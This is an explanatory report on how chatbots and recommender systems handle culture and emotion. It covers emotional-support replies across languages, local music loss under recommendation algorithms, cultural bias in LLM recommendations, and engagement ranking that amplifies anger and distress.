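Lv and colleagues compared models' replies in pairs and ranked them with the Elo system used in chess. GPT-5 came second of nine models at recognising and reasoning about feelings in both Chinese and English, but its replies ranked last in Chinese and second to last in English. In Chinese, GPT-5's replies beat those of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with much lower recognition scores, in only 12% of the comparisons that had a winner.

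In one scenario, a woman has prepared a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary. Her husband comes home late without a gift, though he remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, a chatbot made by the Chinese company ByteDance, put into words the hurt she had only hinted at. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options.

GPT-5's replies in Chinese probably did badly because of their style rather than a lack of Chinese data. The model had done better than most of its rivals at understanding feelings in Chinese, and its replies also did badly in English. Kimi K2 came first in English and second in Chinese. Developers can change a model's reply style in post-training, but better recognition of feelings in newer models won't necessarily fix it.

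### What users say about the support they get

*From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey on this subject, covers only the West. It surveyed 4,641 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and the Netherlands in November 2025. On average, 29% had used a chatbot for emotional support, ranging from about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands to 59% in the United Kingdom. Respondents came from paid online panels, so these figures may overstate chatbot use among the general public.

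Among users, 49% turned to chatbots to manage stress and anxiety, the most common purpose, and 18% wanted company when lonely. British and American users were more positive about chatbots than those in continental Europe. But country explained only 4% to 6% of the variation in trust, perceived benefits and use after the researchers accounted for age, religion, perceived social status and similar characteristics.

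The study is too narrow to show that culture hardly matters. All seven countries are rich and Western, and the questions covered attitudes to chatbots, not whether the replies suited the user's family or customs. The researchers say they picked the countries with the most visitors to ChatGPT, but India, which they left out, almost certainly has more than the Netherlands, which they included.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examines 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. By early 2026, a classifier marked roughly a fifth of the conversations in each country as expressing personal thoughts or feelings. That figure is much too high, because only about 35% of the marked conversations actually did so. The true share might be nearer 7%, plus whatever the classifier missed. The growth in the share is more believable than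 its level, because the marked share rose for 81% of the users whose early and late conversations the researchers could compare.

In the conversations the researchers read, people almost always combined a feeling with a request. One Indian user described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. To answer well, a chatbot has to notice how the user feels, know what Indian families tend to think of such an age gap, and decide how frankly to tell the user. CuLEmo and CEDAR test only the first of these skills, and each answer is a single word.

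People also used the country's main language less when expressing themselves. In India, 69% of expressive conversations were in English, compared with 89% of those in which people gave ChatGPT a task. Most of the difference comes from differences in topic, since the gap within a topic was usually under one percentage point. But in India it was ten points for conversations about emotional struggles and self-worth. A chatbot that handles feelings well only in English would therefore respond worst to some of the people who most need a good response.

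The best evidence on whether chatbots' replies suit their users comes from interviews, because conversation logs can't show this. For *The Typing Cure*, Song, Pendse and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 people from around the world who had used chatbots for their mental health. Jiho, a South Korean, said that "chatting with ChatGPT is like chatting with a person in California". He is fluent in Korean but wrote to it in English because it handled Korean honorifics and cultural subtleties badly. Aditi, in India, received advice that assumed a Western family and wouldn't have worked in hers. Farah, who grew up between Iranian and European cultures, struggled to explain her situation.

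The chatbots in those interviews are now several generations old, and newer ones surely handle Korean better, but the complaint about context has persisted. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), an Asian student at an American university found ChatGPT's advice on academic stress too general because it hadn't asked about the student's background. Another participant said ChatGPT had overlooked how hard it is to talk about mental health in many Asian households.

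More training data wouldn't necessarily help with the first complaint, because a chatbot can't learn from it who is writing. It has to ask, or pick up hints and act on them. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) found that models could usually work out a user's country from one or two hints but often didn't use it, even when choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Telling the models to identify the user's background before answering largely fixed this in the bigger ones. The same instruction hasn't been tested on replies to people in distress. It might improve them, but it could just as easily lead to more remarks about filial piety.

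The need is greatest where people have few alternatives. *Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* (2025) cites an estimate that 95% of Indian adults lack access to mental healthcare. It reasonably assumes that tools trained on Western data may fit India poorly, but interviews suggest that users don't always want a closer fit. Mina, a bisexual woman in South Korea, told Song and colleagues that her parents' remarks about gay people upset her. She found ChatGPT more accepting and attributed this to its American outlook. A chatbot that matched average Korean opinion more closely might have served her worse.

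## Do recommender systems push local culture aside?

Some recommender systems push local culture aside. In a simulation of music listening, one well-known algorithm cut the share of local music in its recommendations by 40%, while two others hardly changed it on average. On data from another service, the first algorithm recommended more local music than people had been playing. The result depends on the algorithm, whose listening the data covers, and how researchers decide which country a song comes from. Language models favour Western films, universities and cities more consistently, but the tests so far have used small or old models.

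### How a large country can outvote a small one

Suppose a music service has ten users. Eight live in a large country and have each played tracks A and B. Two live in a small country and have each played A and a local track, L. ItemKNN, an older form of collaborative filtering, recommends tracks whose listeners overlap with those of the tracks a user has already played. It often measures the overlap with cosine similarity:

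similarity(*x*, *y*) = users who played both / √(users who played *x* × users who played *y*)

| | Log from both countries | Log from the small country only |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of B to A | 8 / √(10 × 8) ≈ 0.89 | No plays of B |
| Similarity of L to A | 2 / √(10 × 2) ≈ 0.45 | 2 / √(2 × 2) = 1 |

Suppose a new user in the small country plays A. A system trained on everyone's data recommends B to her, even though both people in her country who had played A also played L. A system trained only on her country's data recommends L.

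This log represents the small country in proportion to its size. The country has a fifth of the users and a fifth of the plays, so its representation ratio is exactly 1. If the system's only information about a listener is that they played A, then B is a sensible guess, because it suits eight of the ten people who played A. The system goes wrong because it doesn't use where the listener lives, so the problem is partly missing context.

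A single local play can correct it. Suppose the two small-country users had also played a second local track, M. If the newcomer finds and plays L on her own, ItemKNN scores each track by adding its similarity to A and its similarity to L. M scores 0.45 + 1 = 1.45, while B stays at 0.89 because nobody has played both B and L. Newcomers and listeners who have played only international hits are therefore the most likely to miss out on local music.

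Real services have similar imbalances. According to Limelight's *New research examines Australian music in Spotify algorithms*, Spotify has 115 million active users in North America and 12.5 million in Australia, so Australians' preference for local music has little influence on its recommendations.

### Popularity bias and feedback loops

B's advantage over L is a simple case of popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour items that are already popular. B shares four times as many listeners with A as L does. Cosine similarity adjusts for the size of each track's audience, but it only reduces B's advantage to two to one.

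Larger systems show the same tendency. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) tested a model from the streaming service Deezer on a public collection of Spotify playlists. The model recommended songs that were common in the training data disproportionately often, and it never recommended many of the rare ones. The recommendations were very concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.87.

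Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, measured who loses from this. For each of three datasets, he divided 3,000 users into thirds by how much they liked popular items, and calculated

popularity lift = (average popularity of recommended items − average popularity of items in the user's history) / average popularity of items in the user's history

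With a neighbour-based algorithm, the lift for films was 0.64 among the users least interested in hits and 0.20 among those most interested. For anime it was 0.74 and 0.08. Music showed the reverse, at 0.52 and 0.80, perhaps because the measure ignores how often people replay a song. The users least interested in hits also had the least accurate predictions in all three datasets, though the difference for films was small, with an average error of 0.80 on a five-point scale compared with 0.72 for the users most interested in hits.

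Unpopular items are not always local. A Finnish number one may be obscure worldwide, but so is an American band that few Americans have heard of. A recommender could become much better at recommending obscure music without recommending any more Finnish songs to Finns.

Popularity bias can also grow over time, because people play what a system recommends and the system then learns from those plays. Suppose ten newcomers in the small country play A and then accept the system's recommendation of B. In the combined log, B's similarity to A rises from 0.89 to 0.95 and L's falls from 0.45 to 0.32. The small country's own log changes even more. It now has 12 listeners, ten of whom have played B and two L, so B's similarity to A is 0.91 and L's is 0.41. Even a system trained only on that log would now recommend B. Country-specific training works only if the country's log still reflects what people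 there would choose for themselves.

That example assumes that everyone accepts the recommendation and nobody hears L from a friend. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) used a more realistic model, in which choices depend on both a person's own tastes and the recommendations. For every recommender and dataset tested, each person's choices became less varied as the loop went on. But less variety needn't mean less local music, since someone could end up playing only local hits.

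### A hundred rounds on Last.fm

In *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops*, Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested what such a loop does to local music. They started with 2.3 million interactions between about 12,000 users and 100,000 tracks on Last.fm, a website where people log what they listen to. In each round, they trained an algorithm on this data and had it recommend ten new tracks to every user. They then simulated each user playing one of the ten, with the top track about two and a half times as likely to be chosen as the tenth. They added these plays to the data and repeated the process 100 times. By the end, about a third of the average user's history was simulated.

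At the start, users' local share, the fraction of their listening that came from their own country, averaged 18%. The table compares this with the local share of recommendations in the last round. Accuracy, measured in the first round, is a score from 0 to 1 for how well each algorithm ranked tracks that users had played.

| Algorithm | How it chooses | Relative change in local share | Local share at the end | Accuracy |
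|---|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | Finds tracks with overlapping listeners | +0.4% | 18% | 0.26 |
| LightGCN | Learns from the network that links users and tracks | −3.5% | 17% | 0.14 |
| BPR | Learns to rank tracks the user has played above others | −6.6% | 17% | 0.13 |
| MultiVAE | Compresses the user's history and predicts what else fits | −21.2% | 14% | 0.12 |
| NeuMF | Matches users with tracks through a neural network | −39.7% | 11% | 0.08 |
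| Most popular | Offers everyone the most-played tracks | −47.5% | 9% | 0.03 |

The changes for ItemKNN and LightGCN were small enough to be chance. The other four were statistically significant.

The more accurate an algorithm was, the better it preserved the local share, without exception. Six algorithms are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that some of the loss comes from poor personalisation. An algorithm that can't tell users apart recommends hits, and for most users, most hits come from other countries. Lesota and colleagues ran every algorithm with a software library's default settings, so a better-tuned NeuMF might have preserved more local music.

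A company that monitored only the averages would miss large differences between countries and changes in individual users' listening. LightGCN hardly changed the average, but it reduced the local share of listening histories by 35% in Norway and 32% in the Netherlands, and raised it by 49% in Italy. NeuMF reduced it by 67% in Japan but only 3% in the United States. ItemKNN preserved the average best, but it moved individual users' mix of local, American and other music further from its starting point than any other personalised algorithm did.

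For many combinations of country and algorithm, the share of local music fell significantly while the share of American music did not rise significantly, so music from other foreign countries must have filled much of the gap.

American artists received 45% of the interactions in the sample, although American users accounted for only 14%. Listeners in many countries had already chosen American music, so a log with the right number of users from each country would still contain a lot of it.

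The simulation is better evidence of the direction of each algorithm's effect than of what happens to real listeners, because the simulated users never searched for a song, replayed an old one or ignored all ten suggestions. The ranking of algorithms may also differ in other settings. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) used purchase data and found that LightGCN made users much more alike, while NeuMF kept them distinct. The two results are compatible, because an algorithm could recommend different music to each Norwegian user without recommending any Norwegian music.

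### The same algorithms on another service

Other researchers doubted that Last.fm users represented listeners in general. In *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (2024), Matrosova, Louail and colleagues, some of them Deezer staff, repeated a 2022 study by Lesota's group. That study had tested a single round of recommendations and found that NeuMF recommended less local music than people played, while ItemKNN recommended more in most countries.

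Matrosova and colleagues used about four million plays from March 2019 by 30,000 Deezer users, 10,000 each in France, Germany and Brazil. They measured bias as

bias = average over users of (local share of recommendations − local share of listening)

On Deezer, the average bias was positive for both algorithms in all three countries under the original setup: ten recommendations, training on all countries together, and the same source of country labels. On Last.fm, the same setup had given NeuMF a negative bias in all three.

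Last.fm attracts music enthusiasts, many of them English speakers. Among its French users, only one of the ten most-played tracks was by a French artist and only one was in French. Most were older British songs. On Deezer, seven of the top ten were by French artists and six were in French, most of them recent rap or pop. In Brazil, the share of local music was two and a half times as high on Deezer as on Last.fm. So the public Last.fm dataset had its own coverage gap, with few people who mostly play their own country's music. Deezer's users aren't a random sample of each country either, but they are probably closer to ordinary listeners.

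Other choices also changed the sign of the bias. When Matrosova and colleagues trained the algorithms on one country at a time using Last.fm data, NeuMF's bias in Germany became positive and ItemKNN's in Brazil became negative. In one case, NeuMF recommended too little local music in lists of up to 45 tracks but too much in longer ones. Retraining NeuMF on French users with different random starting values sometimes reversed the result.

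Country-specific training therefore gives the right answer in the ten-user example but doesn't reliably lead to more recommendations of local music. A system trained only on Brazilian Last.fm users learns the tastes of Brazilians who use Last.fm, and they play relatively little Brazilian music. It also has less data to learn from, which matters most in the smallest countries.

The Deezer study tested only one round and two algorithms, so it doesn't refute the 100-round simulation. Running the full simulation on Deezer's data would show whether a system that starts by favouring local music keeps doing so.

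### Which country does a song come from?

Both studies depend on unreliable country labels for artists. Massey University's *Spotify Wrapped ghosted NZ music again* criticizes Spotify for apparently not counting ROSÉ or Crowded House as New Zealand artists. ROSÉ was born in New Zealand but became famous in South Korea, so either label is defensible. Other labels are wrong. A table in the Deezer paper gives the Norwegian band a-ha the country code of the Netherlands.

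Matrosova and colleagues compared three sources of labels: Deezer's record of where an artist is active, its record of where the artist comes from, and MusicBrainz, a public encyclopedia that volunteers edit. The last column below gives the possible range for the true local share if the existing labels are correct. The lower figure is the share if none of the unlabelled plays are local, and the upper figure is the share if all of them are.

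| Country | Source of labels | Plays with a label | Local share of labelled plays | Possible local share of all plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Country of activity | 76% | 50% | 38–62% |
| France | Country of origin | 75% | 34% | 26–51% |
| France | MusicBrainz | 76% | 38% | 29–53% |
| Germany | Country of activity | 60% | 40% | 24–64% |
| Germany | Country of origin | 62% | 30% | 18–56% |
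| Germany | MusicBrainz | 69% | 33% | 23–54% |
| Brazil | Country of activity | 41% | 48% | 19–78% |
| Brazil | Country of origin | 36% | 37% | 13–77% |
| Brazil | MusicBrainz | 38% | 38% | 14–76% |

The labels barely narrow down how much local music Brazilians play. It could be more than the French play or much less. The labels also affect the measured bias. In Germany, NeuMF recommended too little local music when the researchers used the country of activity, and too much when they used the country of origin.

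Missing labels could even make recommendations seem biased when they aren't. Popular artists are more likely to have labels, and recommenders favour popular artists, so recommendations probably contain fewer unlabelled tracks than listening histories do. If a study counts unlabelled tracks as foreign, as the Deezer paper's formula implies, this difference will make the recommendations look more local than the listening. Brazil had the poorest labels and the largest positive bias in almost every test. Matrosova and colleagues suggest a different reason for Brazil's result, that many Brazilians on Deezer play almost nothing but local music. Both explanations could be true, and better labels would help to show how much each contributes.

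How songs are labelled can matter to musicians as well as researchers. Poor metadata can misclassify songs by nationality or language and disadvantage smaller artists, according to slides by the team behind a European Union study, ECSA's *Discoverability of Diverse European Cultural Content in the Digital Environment* (2026). To promote Brazilian music, for example, a service would first have to know which of its tracks are Brazilian.

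### What happens on real services

According to Side-Line's *Is Europe’s music being erased on streaming platforms like Spotify?*, the European study also tested the official recommendation tool of a popular streaming service by giving it lists of songs. When a list had no local artists, close to 0% of the recommendations were local in every country examined. Adding local songs raised the local share of the recommendations, but the size of the increase varied by country. In some small countries that share a language with a larger market, the local share of the recommendations stayed well below that of the list.

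The ten-user example predicts this. A newcomer who has played only international hits gets more of them, and playing local songs leads to local recommendations. A shared language could weaken the effect of playing local songs because those songs also have listeners abroad. If many people in the large country had played L as well as B, playing L would no longer distinguish the newcomer from them. Actual recommendations could be more local than the tool's, since it may not use everything the service knows about a real customer, such as the country on the account.

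Clarke, Vroonhof and colleagues (2026) report in the summary of *Study on the discoverability of diverse European cultural content* that domestic artists had 24% of the songs in top streaming charts and artists from other EU countries had 14%. Local music thus keeps a substantial place in the charts, but Portuguese songs rarely reach Poland. In a survey of just over 400 people, 62% felt that algorithms helped them discover music, but Side-Line reports that only 27% said streaming services helped them discover music in other languages.

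Some of the clearest evidence of decline comes from Australia, where local music fell from 13.6% of streaming in 2021 to 9.5% in 2025, according to figures quoted in RMIT's *Rock is now Australia’s most popular streaming genre*. In New Zealand, local music made up 3.8% of streams in the 2025 financial year, a third less than in 2021, according to Massey University. In *Reversing the decline of Australian music* (2025), Will Page, a former chief economist of Spotify, names streaming as the main cause of Australia's decline, among several. He told AAP, in *More money, less exposure*, that the services' algorithms "might recognise language, but they ignore geography".

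Italy is a counterexample. *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (Porcaro and Monaldi, 2025) notes that local artists there have stayed dominant while streaming has grown. Page's remark suggests that this is because Italian songs have few listeners outside Italy, so playing them identifies someone as part of an Italian audience, whereas an algorithm has little basis for distinguishing an Australian rock song from an American one. The University of Melbourne's *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?*, which describes a study of 5,000 playlists in seven English-speaking countries, reports that AI-generated playlists for Australia rely heavily on global listening patterns.

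The language explanation is plausible, but none of these trends isolates the effect of recommendations. The RMIT article points out that streaming puts decades of British and American rock next to new local releases, which could reduce the local share even if the services recommended nothing. Fewer local releases or a run of foreign hits could also reduce it. A service could measure the effect of its personalised recommendations by turning them off for a random group of Australians and comparing what they play with what other Australians play, but no such experiment appears to be public.

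Books and films show similar patterns. Clarke and colleagues found that EU titles usually made up less than 10% of the most popular books on platforms with a global audience, while national titles were much more visible on local platforms and on the national storefronts of international ones. This fits the case for separating countries, although people who choose a local bookshop's website may already prefer local books. *Managing multi-facet bias in collaborative filtering recommender systems* (2023) reports that the uneven geographic spread of producers in film and book data biases recommendations across continents. *MOReGIn* (2024) adds that genre and country are connected in both films and songs. A system that matches a user's favourite genres will therefore also change the mix of countries.

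### Asking a language model instead

A language model can make recommendations without a log of user behavior, because its training text covers films, universities and cities. That could help small countries, whose users' choices are outnumbered in such logs by those of users elsewhere. But the model's recommendations then depend on what people have written, which also has gaps.

In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, a list of 500 highly rated films. They asked it to choose 20 for a user and told it at most one thing about that user.

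| Description of the user | Western films recommended |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| American | 94% |
| German | 91% |
| Muslim | 85% |
| Chinese | 48% |
| Japanese | 22% |
| African | 96% |

A user with no description got nearly the same share of Western films as an American or a German. Andre and colleagues conclude that the model is biased towards Western films and probably learned this from its training text. But they don't report what share of the 500 films was Western. If 90% of them were, a model choosing at random would give the user with no description almost the same result.

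The differences between users are more informative, because everyone's recommendations came from the same list. The model clearly adapted to Japanese users, who got about 16 non-Western films out of 20. The result for African users could mean that the model had little information about African cinema, or that the list of highest-rated films included almost no African ones. Recommending more Japanese films to African users would have improved the score without adding any African films.

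It is also hard to say how much adaptation is desirable. A Japanese user may want Japanese films or may be tired of them. In another test, Andre and colleagues added to the user descriptions that the person was a fan of action movies. For many descriptions, this moved the recommendations closer to those for a user with no stated identity. One fact about a person's taste can therefore reduce the model's reliance on nationality or gender.

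University recommendations can be compared with a better baseline, each country's share of ranked universities. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) invented 360 students from 40 countries and asked three small open models to suggest master's programmes where each student had a good chance of admission. The United States and the United Kingdom received between 52% and 80% of the suggestions, depending on the model, but have about 19% of the universities in the ranking that the researchers used. Their share of the suggestions was therefore about 2.7 to 4.2 times their share of the ranking.

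The models' suggestions covered between 17.4% and 48% of the countries in the ranking. Gemma's covered the fewest, about 21 countries, so they included no university from the home countries of at least 19 of the 40 nationalities. India has about 46 ranked universities, but one model suggested only one of them and the other two suggested none.

19% isn't necessarily the right target, since a student may want to study abroad and American and British universities hold many of the top places in the ranking. But when the researchers asked for universities that were "regionally accessible", the models still suggested hardly any in India or Brazil, so they weren't following the student's request. The same request did bring in universities in Ghana and Nigeria that some of the models had previously left out, which suggests that those models had information about these universities but didn't include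 them by default.

Travel suggestions are even narrower. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) examined 280 answers from PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, about which city someone should visit if they liked art, museums, history or other aspects of culture. The model never named a city in eight of the world's 22 sub-regions, including West, East and Central Africa, the Caribbean and Central Asia. Southern Europe appeared in 49% of answers. London was the only city named in Northern Europe, and Paris accounted for 94% of the mentions in Western Europe. South Asia appeared mainly when the user wanted a spiritual journey.

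Giving everyone the same answer is a problem because people in Lagos or Almaty, for example, might prefer somewhere closer and cheaper. Each of those answers could still be reasonable on its own. Paris is an excellent place for someone who likes museums.

All of these models are small or several generations old. Newer ones have surely learned about more Indian universities and African cities, but that won't stop a model from giving everyone the same answer. Companies can also train language models on their own user logs, as Netflix does with GenRec. That should make the recommendations more personal, but it again lets the preferences of larger groups outweigh those of smaller ones.

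### What would a fair share be?

The ten-user example shows how much the answer depends on the baseline. L is one of three tracks, or 33% of the catalogue. It has 2 of the 20 plays in the log, or 10%, and 2 of the 4 plays by the small country's own users, or 50%. A system that gave small-country listeners 30% local music would be above the 10% baseline but below the other two.

The catalogue is a poor guide to what people want, because much of it has almost no audience. Clarke and colleagues report that streaming services had 184 million tracks in 2023 and that listeners played nearly 80 million of them fewer than ten times. The listening log for all countries combined is a worse guide, because using it means judging every country by the tastes of the largest ones.

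The Last.fm and Deezer studies both compare recommendations with the user's past listening, a form of calibration. This is probably the best baseline for someone with a long history. It doesn't require recommending local music to people who dislike it, and by this standard the losses in the Last.fm simulation would be failures. But it also implies that a newcomer who has played only foreign hits should get no local music. For newcomers, the listening of other people in the same country is a better starting point, as long as the system relies on it less as it learns what the person likes.

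Past listening also includes songs that people played because they were recommended. Matrosova and colleagues kept these plays in their data to match the earlier study, but they suggest training only on music that people chose for themselves. A service could also calculate the baseline from only the music people chose. That wouldn't remove all outside influence, since people search for songs they have heard in shops or on the radio, but it would stop the system from using its own past recommendations as evidence of what people want.

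Music Australia (2025) found that Australians say they love local music and want to hear more of it, but that their listening habits don't match. People may exaggerate their patriotism in surveys, or they might play more local music if they came across it. A trial could help distinguish these explanations by giving some listeners more local recommendations and measuring how often they skipped or saved them.

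Musicians and governments may reasonably want a higher local share than listeners do. An Australian band loses a possible fan when its music never reaches an Australian listener, even if she is happy playing American rock all day. Side-Line notes that EU law requires video platforms to carry 30% European content regardless of what viewers choose, and that no equivalent rule covers music or books.

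## What do recommender systems miss about how people feel?

Recommender systems miss most of how people feel because interaction logs record what people did but rarely why. A log shows the same long viewing time whether someone kept watching out of delight, anger or distress, and it has no label for a bereavement. How systems use emotional data is also a problem. Facebook recorded angry reactions, and its ranking then favoured the posts that drew them.

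### What a click leaves out

Recommenders learn mainly from implicit feedback, meaning behaviour such as clicking, watching or lingering that they treat as a sign of interest. Explicit feedback, such as a rating or a tap on "not interested", is much rarer. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter (now X) ranked posts in April 2023 by predicting ten kinds of engagement. These included lingering on a post for at least two minutes, which people do whether they are pleased or furious.

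Suppose a woman whose father has just died opens a short-video app that ranks clips by how long it predicts she will watch.

1. The app predicts that she will watch a clip of a hospital bedside for 8 seconds. She freezes, and it plays for 40.
2. The log records the clip and the 40 seconds. It has no field for how she felt.
3. The app changes its prediction for similar clips to the average of the old prediction and the new observation, which is 24 seconds. Its prediction for the comedy clips she usually enjoys is 15 seconds, so a second hospital clip now ranks above them.
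4. She can't look away from that one either, and the prediction rises to 32 seconds.

The app is improving by its own measure. Its prediction error fell from 32 seconds on the first clip to 16 on the second, and would fall to 8 on a third. More data of the same kind would make its predictions more accurate, but it would also make her evening worse.

### Two bereavements

A Like is as ambiguous as a long viewing time. Eric Meyer, an American web designer, lost his six-year-old daughter Rebecca in June 2014. That December, Facebook showed him an advertisement for its Year in Review feature, with her photograph and the words "Eric, here's what your year looked like!" He had avoided the feature, but the advertisement kept returning with different festive backgrounds. According to PBS's *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'* (2014), Facebook chose the posts by how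 much engagement they had received. In *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty* (2014), Meyer thought it was hard for software to detect whether people had liked a picture because it was funny or heartbreaking.

One of Meyer's readers replied that Facebook could have searched the comments for words such as "condolences", though someone would have to write a list for every language. Meyer himself wanted Facebook to ask people whether they would like a preview and to leave out the picture until they said yes, which required no knowledge of anyone's feelings. When the post attracted far more attention than he had expected, he apologised to the Year in Review team in *Well, That Escalated Quickly* (2014).

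Gillian Brockell, a video editor at the Washington Post, kept seeing advertisements for baby products after her son was stillborn in late 2018. In an open letter that GeekWire (2018) reprinted, she listed clues to her pregnancy that she had given tech companies, including Instagram hashtags and a due date in an Amazon registry. BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies* reports that she tried to stop the advertisements by marking them as not relevant. She wrote that they then changed to products for new mothers, as though the birth had gone well. Good Morning America quotes her argument that companies able to detect a pregnancy could surely detect a baby's death. The companies had some evidence of the death, because she had announced it online and her friends had replied with crying emoticons.

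Platforms have mostly responded by adding settings. Facebook now lets users hide specific people and dates from its Memories feature, and Google lets them limit ads about pregnancy and parenting. Tommy's, a British pregnancy charity, publishes a guide called *How to stop pregnancy ads following you after a loss*. But a grieving person has to find these settings first, and the settings cover only the subjects that someone at the company thought of.

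### Does ranking by engagement favour anger?

Milli and colleagues tested this on real Twitter feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have put at the top of each person's feed, and they also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and rated which emotions the author had expressed, how the post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

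The posts that Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings normally vary), and made readers angrier, by 0.27. For political posts, the effects were 0.75 and 0.37. In an earlier version of the paper, 62% of the political posts in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one. The ranking therefore added anger to a feed that was already angry because of the accounts people had chosen to follow.

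The ranked posts also made readers a little happier, more anxious and sadder. Engagement may therefore be a better measure of how strongly people feel than of whether the feeling is pleasant.

Participants rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated the ranked political posts lower (by 0.18). The researchers then re-ranked each person's 20 or so posts by what they said they wanted to see. The posts in the new feed were happier and less angry, but also more one-sided. People mostly lost posts by political opponents and posts hostile to their own side, while the amount of hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

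The audit is good evidence that ranking by engagement added anger beyond what users had chosen. But it is nearly four years old, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also all lived in one country, so the audit can't show whether ranking favours the same emotions in places where people value calm more than excitement.

### Distress in short-video feeds

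Short-video apps rely even more on watch time. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 21 people who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants complained that platforms couldn't distinguish viewers who were satisfied by a video from those who were enraged by it. One participant often saw a "heavy video" when opening an app, which affected their mood for the whole day.

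The workshop participants didn't want only cheerful videos. Other people's accounts of illness could comfort them at the right moment, so a filter that removed everything sad would also remove something they valued. The workshops recorded what participants believed about their feeds, and those beliefs may be wrong. Most participants were also white.

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) measured what TikTok recommended to 30 automated accounts over a week in January 2026. Half the accounts began with searches that expressed distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half with searches for help, such as "depression help". A language model then identified videos about mental health, and each account followed one of three rules for watching them.

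| What the account did | Share of recommended videos about mental health |
|---|---|
| Watched mental health videos for longer | About 45% |
| Watched every video for about the same time | 16–20% |
| Skipped mental health videos and watched others for longer | 11–13% |

The first search had little effect on these shares, but it did affect the mix of supportive and harmful videos. Among accounts that watched mental health videos for longer, those that had searched for help received more supportive videos than harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress received more harmful videos than supportive ones. Both groups received harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm.

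The labels for harmful videos were only moderately accurate. Every account in the study also began with a mental health search, so some of the 11–20% may be what any new user sees. The difference between 45% and 11–13% is too large for these two problems to explain.

*Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) examined a month of TikTok data shared by 42 patients with eating disorders. Patients who received more videos tagged as about recovery also received more that promoted eating disorders, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The correlation was still 0.81 after adjusting for the total number of videos each patient received. TikTok's system may treat the two subjects as one interest, or the patients may have watched both.

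The tags are also unreliable. In a separate sample of 250 posts with recovery hashtags, half contained material that could encourage an eating disorder, such as weight comparisons. A recommender that promoted everything tagged "recovery" would therefore promote some of the material it was meant to avoid.

### Do people in different countries hear the same mood?

Some recommenders use emotional labels, particularly for music. A service can label songs as sad, calm or energetic and choose among them to suit a listener's mood. But someone has to decide what a song's mood is, and that decision can depend on their culture.

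*GlobalMood* (Lee, Çelen and colleagues, 2025) reports that most existing mood labels for music are in English. One widely used dataset sorts about 250 Western songs into five groups of moods. For another, American students labelled 500 Western pop and rock songs. A collection of more than 18,000 songs has more varied tags, but nearly all of them are in English too.

An earlier study with the same lead author, *Cross-cultural Mood Perception in Pop Songs* (Lee, Höger and colleagues, 2021), played 360 songs to 166 people in Brazil, South Korea and the United States. Average ratings of sadness, energy and danceability were almost the same in all three countries, with correlations above 0.93 after correcting for noise. Brazilians and Koreans agreed less about which songs expressed love (0.63) or sounded dreamy (0.41). Koreans also disagreed among themselves about "dreamy", so the word itself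 may explain part of the difference.

The study found that Spotify's automatic mood scores matched listeners' ratings about equally well in all three countries. This result is limited because the researchers could test only four scores, all for qualities on which the countries already agreed. The scores matched ratings less closely for familiar songs, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four. The researchers suggest that personal memories may affect how people hear songs they know.

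For *GlobalMood*, people in five countries first suggested mood words in their own languages, including some that an English list would miss, such as a Korean word for pleading. Others then rated 1,180 songs from 59 countries. The table shows how closely the ratings matched between countries and between groups within a country.

| Word | Correlation between countries | Correlation within a country |
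|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Fun | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Love | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Sad | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Rhythmic | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Happy | 0.37 | 0.45 |

For most of the words, people disagreed with their compatriots about as much as with foreigners. The researchers emphasise that "happy" means somewhat different things in different countries, but its two correlations differ by only 0.08, and their margins of error overlap considerably.

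Labels from native speakers can help a weak model. Training CLAP, an open model that matches sounds with text, on these labels raised the correlation between its ratings and people's from 0.08 to 0.31, with the largest gain in Arabic. When the labels were first translated into English, the correlation reached only 0.13. However, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.50 without this training, which is about as well as people agree with each other. For leading models, this gap may already have mostly closed in these five languages.

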